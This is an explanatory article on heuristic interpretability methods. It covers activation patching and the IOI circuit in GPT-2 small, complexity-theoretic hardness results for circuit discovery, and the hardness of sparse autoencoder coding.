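# Heuristic interpretability methods: hard problems, inconsistent results and compounding errors

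## What interpretability methods try to compute, and why they use heuristics

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the procedure that results, and a person can read every weight in a language model without learning why the model produced one word rather than another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. It judges success by whether understanding the mechanism lets someone predict what the network will do on new inputs, change its behaviour, or notice when an AI system's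 internal processing points towards something dangerous.

Most of the procedures that interpretability researchers use are heuristics. A heuristic runs fast and often gives a useful answer, but with no guarantee of how good the answer is. How much the lack of a guarantee matters depends on which exact computation the heuristic replaces and why researchers cannot run that computation.

### The network as a graph

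A network is a large number of simple calculations that feed into one another. Researchers draw it as a graph, in which each node is a calculation and each edge carries a result from one node to another. The smallest usual node is a neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the output of earlier layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a layer contains two larger kinds of unit, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it gives every token so far an attention weight, then copies over a mixture of transformed information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each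 position separately.

Heads and MLPs pass results to one another through the residual stream, a running list of numbers the model keeps for each token position. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a notation for it close to that of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). If x is the stream entering an attention layer with twelve heads, the stream leaving it is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). Each head adds its output to the stream, so a head in an early layer can influence anything that comes later. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

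This additive design produces a dense graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test case, is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. But in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in it, using heads and MLPs as the nodes. An analyst may instead use single neurons, or "features" that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) has learned to pick out. "Component" here means any of these units or the connections between them.

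An activation is the value a component outputs for a particular input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

### Testing a component by changing it

A recorded activation shows what a head computed, but not whether the rest of the network used it. To test this, researchers overwrite the activation during a run and see how the output changes. Much of this work uses one small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model rates "Mary" as more likely than "John".

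Ablation overwrites an activation with a fixed value, either zero or the component's average over some set of inputs. Patching overwrites it with the value that the same component had on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends first running the model on an altered sentence and saving its activations. Here the altered sentence might end "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence again, replacing one head's activation with the saved one, and repeats this for each head. If the logit difference drops, that head carries information about whatever differs between the two sentences. The experiment misses any head that responds in the same way to both sentences, however much the model relies on it, so the choice of altered sentence determines which heads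 the experiment can find.

The direction of copying matters too. Copying an activation from the altered sentence into the original tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give very different results. If component C works only when A and B both do, spoiling either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one of them repairs nothing. If C needs only one of the two, spoiling A alone changes nothing, because B still works. In both cases, a sweep that tests one component at a time in the wrong direction finds C but misses A and B.

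Researchers must also choose what value to substitute for a component's activation. A component may never output zero in ordinary use, so setting it to zero can break the network for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that inserting an average activation is quite different from inserting many sampled activations and averaging their effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics and corruption methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice could change the interpretability result.

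### What a circuit claim says

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that someone proposes produces a given behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and matched them to a procedure that a person could follow: find the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pass that signal on and make later heads attend less to "John". "Name mover" heads, near the end of the network, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Of the four other groups, two help to detect the repetition, one makes the right answer less likely, and one acts only when the name movers fail.

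Wang and colleagues tested the claim that 26 heads perform IOI on sentences from 15 templates. On these sentences, the full model's average logit difference is 3.56, and the model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Even this depends on the set-up, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on the task as roughly 80%. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This closeness is called the circuit's faithfulness. They left the MLPs intact throughout, and the model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. "These 26 heads perform IOI" therefore means that the heads preserve 87% of the logit difference on these templates when the MLPs are in place and these averages replace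 the other heads.

Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness over edges. They set i = 1 for edges inside the circuit and i = 0 for edges outside it, then feed each node the sum of i·z + (1 − i)·z′ over its incoming edges, where z is the sending node's output during the test run and z′ is its output on an altered sentence. They rescale the circuit's score m to (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b and b′ are the whole model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so that 1 means a perfect match. Their altered IOI sentence changes only the second "John" to a third name, while Wang and colleagues take their averages from sentences in which all the names are new, so two papers can both report a faithful IOI circuit but have measured different things.

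A faithful circuit can also omit components that matter. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Yet a simpler circuit without these backup heads was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, against 0.46. They therefore also required completeness, which means that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after one removes any subset of the circuit's components from both.

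### Why nobody checks every subset

The circuit's 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and testing each one requires runs over many sentences. Wang and colleagues judged the full search intractable and used three faster methods to look for subsets whose removal reveals a mismatch between the circuit and the model. Removing random subsets and removing whole groups of heads revealed no serious mismatch. A greedy search, which builds a subset one component at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. If they had used only the first two methods, they would have had good reason to call the circuit complete. The largest mismatch may exceed 3.09, since greedy search can miss the worst subset.

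Finding a circuit from scratch is a larger search, because the candidates are all the subsets of the network's components. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years, and a computer twice as fast could handle only one more component in the same time. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2.2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and the number of subsets of its 32,491 edges has 9,781 digits. Patching each component once takes far fewer tests, and researchers do it routinely, but testing components one at a time misses arrangements such as backup heads.

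But a problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Suppose there are 100 towns with a possible road between every pair, and we want the cheapest set of roads that connects them all. There are 100⁹⁸ ways to connect the towns without a redundant road, far more than 2¹⁰⁰, but a computer can find the cheapest almost at once. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a new method for this problem whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph of towns and roads. Fast methods are possible because the problem has structure that lets an algorithm discard nearly all candidates without examining them. Whether circuit search has such structure is a question for complexity theory.

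### Guarantees, and problems without fast algorithms

Suppose the smallest faithful circuit for some behaviour has 20 components. An exact algorithm returns a circuit of that size. An approximation algorithm may return a larger one, but its size has a proven limit, such as 25 components if the guarantee is "within 5 of the smallest" or 40 if it is "within a factor of 2". Some algorithms have a probabilistic guarantee instead, such as a high chance of being right on any given input. A heuristic might return 21 components or 90, and we can't tell from its output how close that is to the smallest possible. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many questions about circuits and finds that a good number of them have neither a fast exact algorithm nor a fast approximation algorithm.

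Results of this kind compare a new problem with an old one, most famously satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem is to decide whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For example, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) is true when x and z are true and y is false. Checking a proposed assignment is quick even for an enormous formula, but finding one that works can be hard because n variables allow 2ⁿ assignments.

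P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives another example that somewhat resembles circuit search, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. To prove that an interpretability question is NP-hard, a theorist shows how to quickly translate any instance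 of a known NP-hard problem into a network and a question about it. A fast way to answer the question would then solve the original problem quickly too.

These results show intractability only if P is not equal to NP, which remains unproved. Most theorists believe it, partly because decades of work on SAT have produced no polynomial-time algorithm, and Aaronson is 96% confident of it. A related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. "NP-hard" therefore does not mean "takes exponential time". Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits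 in any computer's memory, so the refutation has had no practical effect so far.

NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers could work well on the problems people care about, and trained networks might likewise be easy cases. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because so little is known about which cases arise, and they take the failures of existing heuristics as a sign that real networks are hard too. The second argument is weaker, since a poor heuristic also fails on easy cases. There is still reason for caution, because a circuit's completeness, in Wang and colleagues' sense, is harder to confirm than a SAT solution. Anyone can quickly check a satisfying assignment, but testing many subsets of a circuit without finding a bad one does not prove the circuit complete, since a single bad subset among those left untested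 would refute it.

The case for caution about interpretability results consists of three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- The methods have poorly understood properties. Adolfi and colleagues observe that circuit-finding heuristics often give discrepant results, and Sharkey and colleagues hold that current ways of splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.
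- The problems beneath the methods are hard, so that better engineering alone will not produce a procedure that is both fast and always right.
- Errors build up when researchers chain methods together, for instance when they search for a circuit among features that another approximation supplied and then label what the search returns.

Assuming P ≠ NP, proofs can establish whether these problems are computationally hard. Whether heuristic methods give inconsistent results and whether their errors compound are largely empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between methods and models.

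## Stating the question precisely, and how hard each version is

"Finding the circuit" for a behaviour can mean several things. The circuit may be a set of components that produces the behaviour on its own, or a set whose removal destroys it, and these sets can differ in a network with backup heads. The circuit may have to work on one sentence or on every possible input, and be fairly small or as small as possible. Each combination of these choices is a separate computational problem, and some are much harder than others.

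*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that two of these problems are NP-hard, even for a researcher who can see every weight and change any activation at will. The paper responds to a hope among cognitive scientists that this access would make artificial networks easier to explain than brains. In 2025 Adolfi and colleagues extended the analysis to many questions about circuits.

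### What a researcher can ask for

The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which here means whole networks made only of layers of neurons. Each neuron counts as a component. A circuit is a subset of the neurons together with all the connections between them. Running the circuit means deleting every other neuron, which is equivalent to zero ablation.

A local circuit has to agree with the full network on given inputs, usually just one in the formal definitions, while a global circuit has to agree on every possible input. In the bounded version of a problem, the task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons, and in the minimum version it is to find the smallest circuit. A circuit is minimal if no smaller circuit inside it also meets the requirement, which is a weaker property than being the smallest. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the same output, one through 5 neurons and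 one through 40. The 40-neuron route can be minimal, if no smaller part of it is enough, but it is far from the minimum size.

A *sufficient circuit* gives the same output as the full network when the rest of the network is removed. This is the strictest form of faithfulness. A researcher can run the circuit in place of the network on the inputs it covers and, if it is small, read it as a short description of how the network produces the output. If the circuit is also minimal, removing any one of its neurons makes it insufficient.

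A *necessary circuit* is a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, so deleting it disables all of them, including any backups. GPT-2 small's name mover heads would fail the equivalent test for attention heads, because when they are deleted, other heads take over the copying.

An *ablation set* is any set of neurons whose deletion changes the network's output. Every necessary circuit is an ablation set, but the converse is false. Deleting a few neurons may leave an inhibitory neuron unopposed, so that the damaged network gives the wrong output even though a smaller part of that network would still give the right one. Clamping is the same problem, except that the neurons are held at a chosen value instead of deleted.

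A *patching set* is a set of neurons that can make the network give its output for one input, y, while it runs on another input, x. The researcher runs the network on x but replaces these neurons' activations with the ones they had on y. The same set has to work for every x in a given collection. A researcher could use these neurons as control points to steer the output or to decide where to edit the model.

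*Robustness* is the question of whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons one deletes from a group the researcher has already picked. The answer measures how much redundancy supports the behaviour. If the group is the whole network, the largest k for which the output always stays the same is one less than the size of the smallest ablation set.

### How a hardness proof works

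One can quickly check a proposed sufficient circuit on one input by deleting the other neurons, running what is left and comparing the outputs, so the bounded local problem is in NP. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is NP-complete by translating another NP-complete problem, the clique problem, into it. An example of the clique problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.

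The translation builds a network with four layers. The first layer has a single input neuron, set to 1. The second has one neuron for each user, and all of these fire. The third has one neuron for each friendship, which fires only if the neurons for both friends do. The last layer has a single output neuron, which outputs 1 only if at least 44,850 friendship neurons fire, the number of pairs among 300 people. The full network outputs 1 as long as the users have at least that many friendships in total.

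We can now ask whether this network contains a sufficient circuit of at most 45,152 neurons. To output 1, the circuit must include at least 44,850 friendship neurons. It also needs the input and output neurons, which leaves room for 300 users. Those users can have 44,850 friendships among themselves only if every pair are friends. So a circuit of this size exists exactly when a group of 300 mutual friends exists, and a fast method for finding circuits would also find cliques.

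This network is simple, with one input, and anyone can read all its weights. Choosing neurons for the circuit is still hard because they work only in combination. A friendship neuron is useless unless the circuit also contains both of its users, and a user is useless without enough friends in the circuit.

### Earlier questions about inputs

Theorists first applied this approach to explanations that refer only to a model's inputs, not its internal parts. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2025) credits the idea of measuring explainability by computational complexity to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet et al., 2020). The 2020 paper compared multilayer perceptrons with simpler models by how hard it is to answer questions about each.

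One such question is which facts are a sufficient reason for a model's decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan, a sufficient reason is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. The shortest sufficient reason is usually the most useful. A contrastive explanation is a set of facts that one could change to get the loan approved. Ordyniak and colleagues find that some explanations are hard to compute even for models that a person can read directly, such as decision trees and lists of if-then rules.

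For multilayer perceptrons, Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. The proof uses the friendship network again, without its first layer, so the users become the inputs. Setting 300 of these inputs to 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever the others are, exactly when those 300 users are all friends with one another.

Shapley values, a popular way to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs, have the same exponential growth in combinations. They average what each input contributes when added to every possible subset of the others, so n inputs give 2ⁿ subsets to consider. Decision trees have a structure that allows shortcuts, which many other models lack.

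### One input, or every input

The number of inputs needed to preserve a model's predictions can depend on whether the question is local or global. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a small example, a trained classifier of handwritten digits that reads each image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Keeping 11 blocks is enough to preserve its predictions on 510 distinct held-out images, but 15 are needed to preserve them on all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion. For each of the four extra blocks, a pair of images shows why it is needed. In one pair, the images differ only in the top-left block, which the 11-block version drops, and the classifier gives them different labels.

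For circuits, moving from local to global makes the problem computationally harder. A bounded local problem is to decide whether there is a circuit that passes one quick check. The global problem is to decide whether there is a circuit that passes the check for every input, and a network with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ of them. Problems of this form, where one choice must pass a quick check in every case, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ (sigma-two-p), which contains NP and which theorists believe to be larger. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the bounded global sufficient circuit problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest in the class.

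The proof starts from logical formulas that are true under every assignment, such as "(x and y) or (not x) or (not y) or (x and not y)". The last part is superfluous here, since the other three cover every case. Deciding whether k parts of such a formula are enough to cover every case is known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The proof builds a network with two neurons for each part, so that a small enough global circuit exists exactly when a short enough formula does.

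Even checking a global circuit that someone else has found is hard in general. A single input on which its output differs from the network's refutes it, but the only obvious way to confirm it is to check every input. The class coNP consists of problems in which a "no" answer can be checked quickly. Simas proves that a similar task, deciding whether one input variable can be dropped from a compactly described system without changing its decisions, is coNP-complete.

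Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between local and global problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified version of a model matches it on a test set but not elsewhere. The gap explains why researchers rarely test the global claim, but not why so many circuits would fail the test, which depends on the network and on how the researcher chose the test set. Researchers also don't usually need agreement on every possible input, since most of the 4.3 billion images in Simas's example look nothing like a digit and most strings of tokens are not sentences. A claim such as "this circuit works on nearly all sentences of this form" falls between the local and global definitions, and the theorems don't establish how hard it is to show.

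Adolfi and colleagues also ask how many sufficient circuits a network contains. If there are many, a heuristic is more likely to find one, but the behaviour also has more competing explanations. The class #P ("sharp P") consists of problems that count the solutions of an NP problem. A fast algorithm for the hardest of them would also solve every problem in NP and Σ₂ᵖ quickly. Counting local sufficient circuits is #P-complete. Counting global ones is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P. The proofs do not show that it is in #P, because there is no quick way to check whether a circuit is globally sufficient.

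The table gives the main results. "NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ" means that the problem is at least as hard as anything in NP and no harder than the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, but its exact complexity is unknown.

| Question about a network | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a minimal one of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
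| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Is there an ablation or clamping set of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Is there a patching set of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find a quasi-minimal patching set of any size | polynomial time | open |
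| Is there a necessary circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the output survive any k deletions from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond only to a given concept? | polynomial time | open |

### Shallow networks and small circuits

These problems might be hard only for deep networks or large circuits. If so, the hardness results would matter less in practice, since many researchers expect a behaviour to depend on a small part of the model. Parameterized complexity theory studies whether a problem becomes easier when some quantity k stays small. It calls a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the problem, f is any computable function and c is a constant. The running time may grow very quickly with k, but for a fixed k it grows only polynomially with n.

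To find k = 10 neurons out of n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ · n steps needs about a million, whereas trying every group of 10 means testing about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

A W[1]-hard problem has no algorithm of the faster type unless a widely believed conjecture, written FPT ≠ W[1], is false. The standard example is the clique problem, with k as the size of the group of friends. In the friendship network, the depth is always four, there is one input and one output, every connection weight is 0 or 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Finding sufficient circuits is therefore W[1]-hard even when *all* of these quantities are small at once. Similar results hold for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits. Limiting the total number of neurons does help, because one can then try every subset, but a large model has too many subsets to try.

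### Approximate answers

A researcher who can't find the smallest circuit might settle for one that is nearly as small. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation:

- an additive guarantee, such as "within 5 neurons of the smallest";
- a multiplicative scheme, which can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size if one allows it more time;
- a fast algorithm that gives a wrong answer in only a small number of cases;
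- a fast algorithm that uses random choices and has a high probability of being right on every input;
- an algorithm that is always right and has a high probability of being fast.

For bounded versions of sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, they rule out all five under standard conjectures.

A polynomial-time algorithm with an additive guarantee would imply P = NP. Suppose such an algorithm always came within 5 neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit. We could join six copies of the hard part of a network into one large network and run the algorithm on it. The resulting circuit would have at most 5 superfluous neurons, so at least one of the six copies would have none. That copy would solve the original problem exactly. The same argument works for any fixed number.

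Some of the other results are narrower than they seem. For sufficient circuits, the proof rules out methods that get arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but a method that always came within a factor of two might still exist. For necessary circuits and patching sets, the proofs rule out approximation within any constant factor. The result on rare errors is also weak in practice. It rules out algorithms whose number of errors grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the number of possible networks grows exponentially. A heuristic that failed on one network in a thousand would be useful to many researchers, but it would make far more errors than that, so the theorem does not rule it out.

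### Questions with fast answers

A sufficient circuit is quasi-minimal if we know at least one neuron in it whose deletion makes the circuit give the wrong output. Adolfi and colleagues call this neuron the breaking point. The other neurons may be superfluous.

A binary search finds such a circuit quickly. For example, a network might have eight neurons, A to H, which the search considers deleting in that order. The output is right with nothing deleted and wrong with everything deleted, so at some point a single deletion must turn a right output into a wrong one. The search first deletes A to D together. If the output is still right, a tipping point lies further on, so the search tries deleting A to F. If the output is now wrong, it tries A to E. If that gives the right output, adding F to the deletions tips the result, so the circuit is {F, G, H} and F is its breaking point.

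Each test halves the range, so the same procedure would take at most 8 tests for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 15 for its 32,491 edges. It works even if the output switches between right and wrong several times along the way, because the search always keeps a right output at one end of the range and a wrong one at the other. A similar search finds quasi-minimal patching sets, over a range from no activations copied from y to all of them copied.

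The result depends on the order of deletion. If the search had started from H instead of A, it might have returned {A, B, C} with C as the breaking point, and both answers would be correct. If A is indispensable and comes first, every test fails and the search returns the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to put the neurons that seem least important first, which should tend to give smaller circuits but doesn't guarantee them. The breaking point is indispensable to the circuit but not necessarily to the full network, where deleting F may change nothing because {A, B, C} can still produce the behaviour. A researcher who wants to switch off a behaviour would have to test the deletion separately in the full network.

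Deleting superfluous neurons one at a time until no superfluous ones remain does not guarantee a minimal circuit. Greedy circuit searches do something like this. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Deleting either one alone changes the output, so both seem necessary, but deleting both changes nothing. This is why the table lists finding a minimal circuit of any size as open, although finding a quasi-minimal one is easy.

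The choice of components also matters. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* reports that a circuit can fail a minimality test but pass it when the analyst splits its components more finely. For example, a cancelling pair of neurons fails the test as superfluous when treated as a single component, but passes when each neuron is its own component, because neither can be removed alone.

Checking robustness becomes feasible when the group of neurons is small. A group of 20 has about a million subsets to delete, and testing each one on a given input takes a single run. A larger network makes each run slower but does not add to the number of subsets. This makes it practical to check, for example, whether a handful of suspected backup components can stand in for one another. For a group of 100, testing every combination of up to three deletions takes 166,750 runs. Proving robustness on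 all inputs this way requires repeating the whole test for each one, which is practical only if the network also has few possible inputs. With 20 binary input variables and a group of 20 neurons, this already takes about a trillion runs. Nobody has shown whether a small group alone makes the global problem tractable.

The search for concept neurons, which Adolfi and colleagues call "gnostic neurons", is easier still. These are neurons whose activation is above a threshold on every example of a concept and below it on every counterexample. One can run the network on all the examples and counterexamples, record the activations and check each neuron separately. Such a neuron may have no influence on the output, but the problem stays easy if one also tests for that.

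All these questions are tractable because none of them requires an open-ended choice among combinations of neurons. The binary search follows one fixed order, the robustness test checks subsets of a small group, and the search for concept neurons does not combine neurons.

### From the theorems to real networks

The hardness proofs concern the worst case. They construct networks whose weights are set by hand to encode combinatorial puzzles, and training may never produce networks like these. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find. Redundancy is one candidate, since a heuristic is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if there are many. But they reply that redundancy would have a drawback, because a network with many sufficient circuits also has many competing explanations of its behaviour.

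They add that the evidence so far is against such helpful structure. One study they rely on, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), tested six published circuits for whether they preserve the model's behaviour, how far they localise it and whether they are minimal. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the ideal standard, and those found in trained transformers met it to varying degrees. We would expect this result if good circuits are hard to find, but also if trained transformers contain no small, clean circuits for these tasks, in which case no algorithm could find them, however long it ran.

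Structure helps when someone knows what it is. Simas did not have to run the digit classifier on 4.3 billion images, because the classifier is built from decision trees, which divide the possible images into boxes with one prediction each. Comparing the boxes settles the question. But Simas also points out that finding and validating such structure is extra work. With a trained language model, that work is much of what interpretability researchers are trying to do.

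SAT solvers are another reason for optimism, because they often succeed on large NP-complete problems. The bounded local versions of sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping and patching are NP-complete, so one can translate them into SAT problems in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this partly because computer scientists understand SAT solvers better than interpretability heuristics, but they do not report trying it. A formula that encodes the arithmetic of every weight in a large language model would still be enormous, and no such translation exists for global sufficient circuits unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP. Other researchers are trying to find circuits with proofs attached, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

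It is less clear how far the results apply to the circuits researchers usually study. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons in language models, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). But the circuit for indirect object identification is a set of attention heads with the MLPs left intact, so finding it is a different problem. NP-hardness also describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so we cannot use it to work out how long a search over exactly 144 heads must take.

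The proofs also require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted a circuit that recovered 87% of the logit difference. In a network that can only output 0 or 1, allowing a small error on a single input makes no difference, because any wrong output is off by 1. A graded score averaged over many sentences might be easier to satisfy. Adolfi and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that allowing continuous values does not always make a problem easier. Linear programming, which means finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints, is easy with fractional values and NP-complete when every variable must be 0 or 1. But finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points is hard both on a grid and in the continuous plane.

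In 2024, Adolfi and colleagues suggested that messy results in interpretability are partly due to "compounding errors", and that their results on approximation imply that these errors cannot stay small. But those results mostly concern the size of a circuit. A circuit with 90 neurons instead of 21 takes longer to read and may lead a researcher to assign roles to neurons that have none, yet it can still reproduce the network's output perfectly. The theorems do not show how a mistake at one step affects the output of the next, which is the evidence needed to show that errors grow when researchers chain methods together.

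Adolfi and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation is for and then looking for a tractable question that serves that purpose. For instance, someone who wants to disable a behaviour may need only one set of neurons whose deletion reliably disables it, not the smallest circuit that produces it.

Several questions remain open, including whether a fast algorithm can find quasi-minimal circuits that hold on every input and how closely one can approximate the smallest minimal circuit. The most important question for everyday work is probably whether a fast algorithm can find a minimal local circuit of any size. Such an algorithm would give researchers circuits with no unnecessary parts, although a much smaller circuit might still exist elsewhere in the network.

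## Choosing the units: features learned by sparse autoencoders

A circuit made of neurons is readable only if someone can say what each neuron does, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer activate, and none of them represents only red.

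One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more properties of its input than its activation has numbers. For example, it could store two properties, p and q, in the single number p − q. If only p is present, at strength 3, the number is 3. If only q is present, at strength 2, the number is −2. A readout that takes positive values as p and negative values as q is exactly right in both cases. It goes wrong only when both properties are present, since 3 − 2 = 1 looks like a weak p. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the share of variance this readout misses shrinks towards zero as the two properties become rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the directions for different properties are perpendicular but do not line up with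 the neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, called a dictionary. Each direction is a feature. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are:

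z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The encoder weights W_enc and the biases b_pre and b_enc give each feature a score, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The result is the code z, which has one coefficient per feature. The columns of W_dec are the features. A dictionary usually has far more features than the activation has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. These SAEs have 32,768 features for 512-dimensional activations and use only 16 features at each token.

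Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. A larger λ gives sparser coefficients and worse reconstructions. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses directly how many features are active.

Suppose the activation is x = (4, 3) and the dictionary has three features, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6). The codes 4a + 3b and 5c both reconstruct x exactly, but 5c uses fewer features and has a smaller penalty, 5λ instead of 7λ. If the encoder scores each feature by how far x extends along it, the scores are 4, 3 and 5. TopK with k = 1 keeps only c and reconstructs x exactly. With k = 2 it also keeps a, and the reconstruction is 5c + 4a = (8, 3). ReLU keeps all three features and gives (8, 6). These errors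 arise because c overlaps with a and b, so the encoder counts the shared part more than once. Training reduces this by adjusting the encoder's weights and biases.

The penalty also makes coefficients too small. If c is the only active feature and has coefficient z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best coefficient is 4.5, although the true one is 5. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for using TopK. They also had to deal with "dead" features, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died, but only 7% did in their largest SAE, which has 16 million features and reads activations from GPT-4.

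### The search that the encoder replaces

Once the dictionary is fixed, finding the best code means searching over combinations of features. There are about 8 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 16 features out of 32,768. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that finding the code with the fewest features that reconstructs a vector to within a given error is NP-hard. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, credit Garey and Johnson with the result for exact reconstruction, and show that the problem stays NP-hard when coefficients cannot be negative, as in a ReLU SAE.

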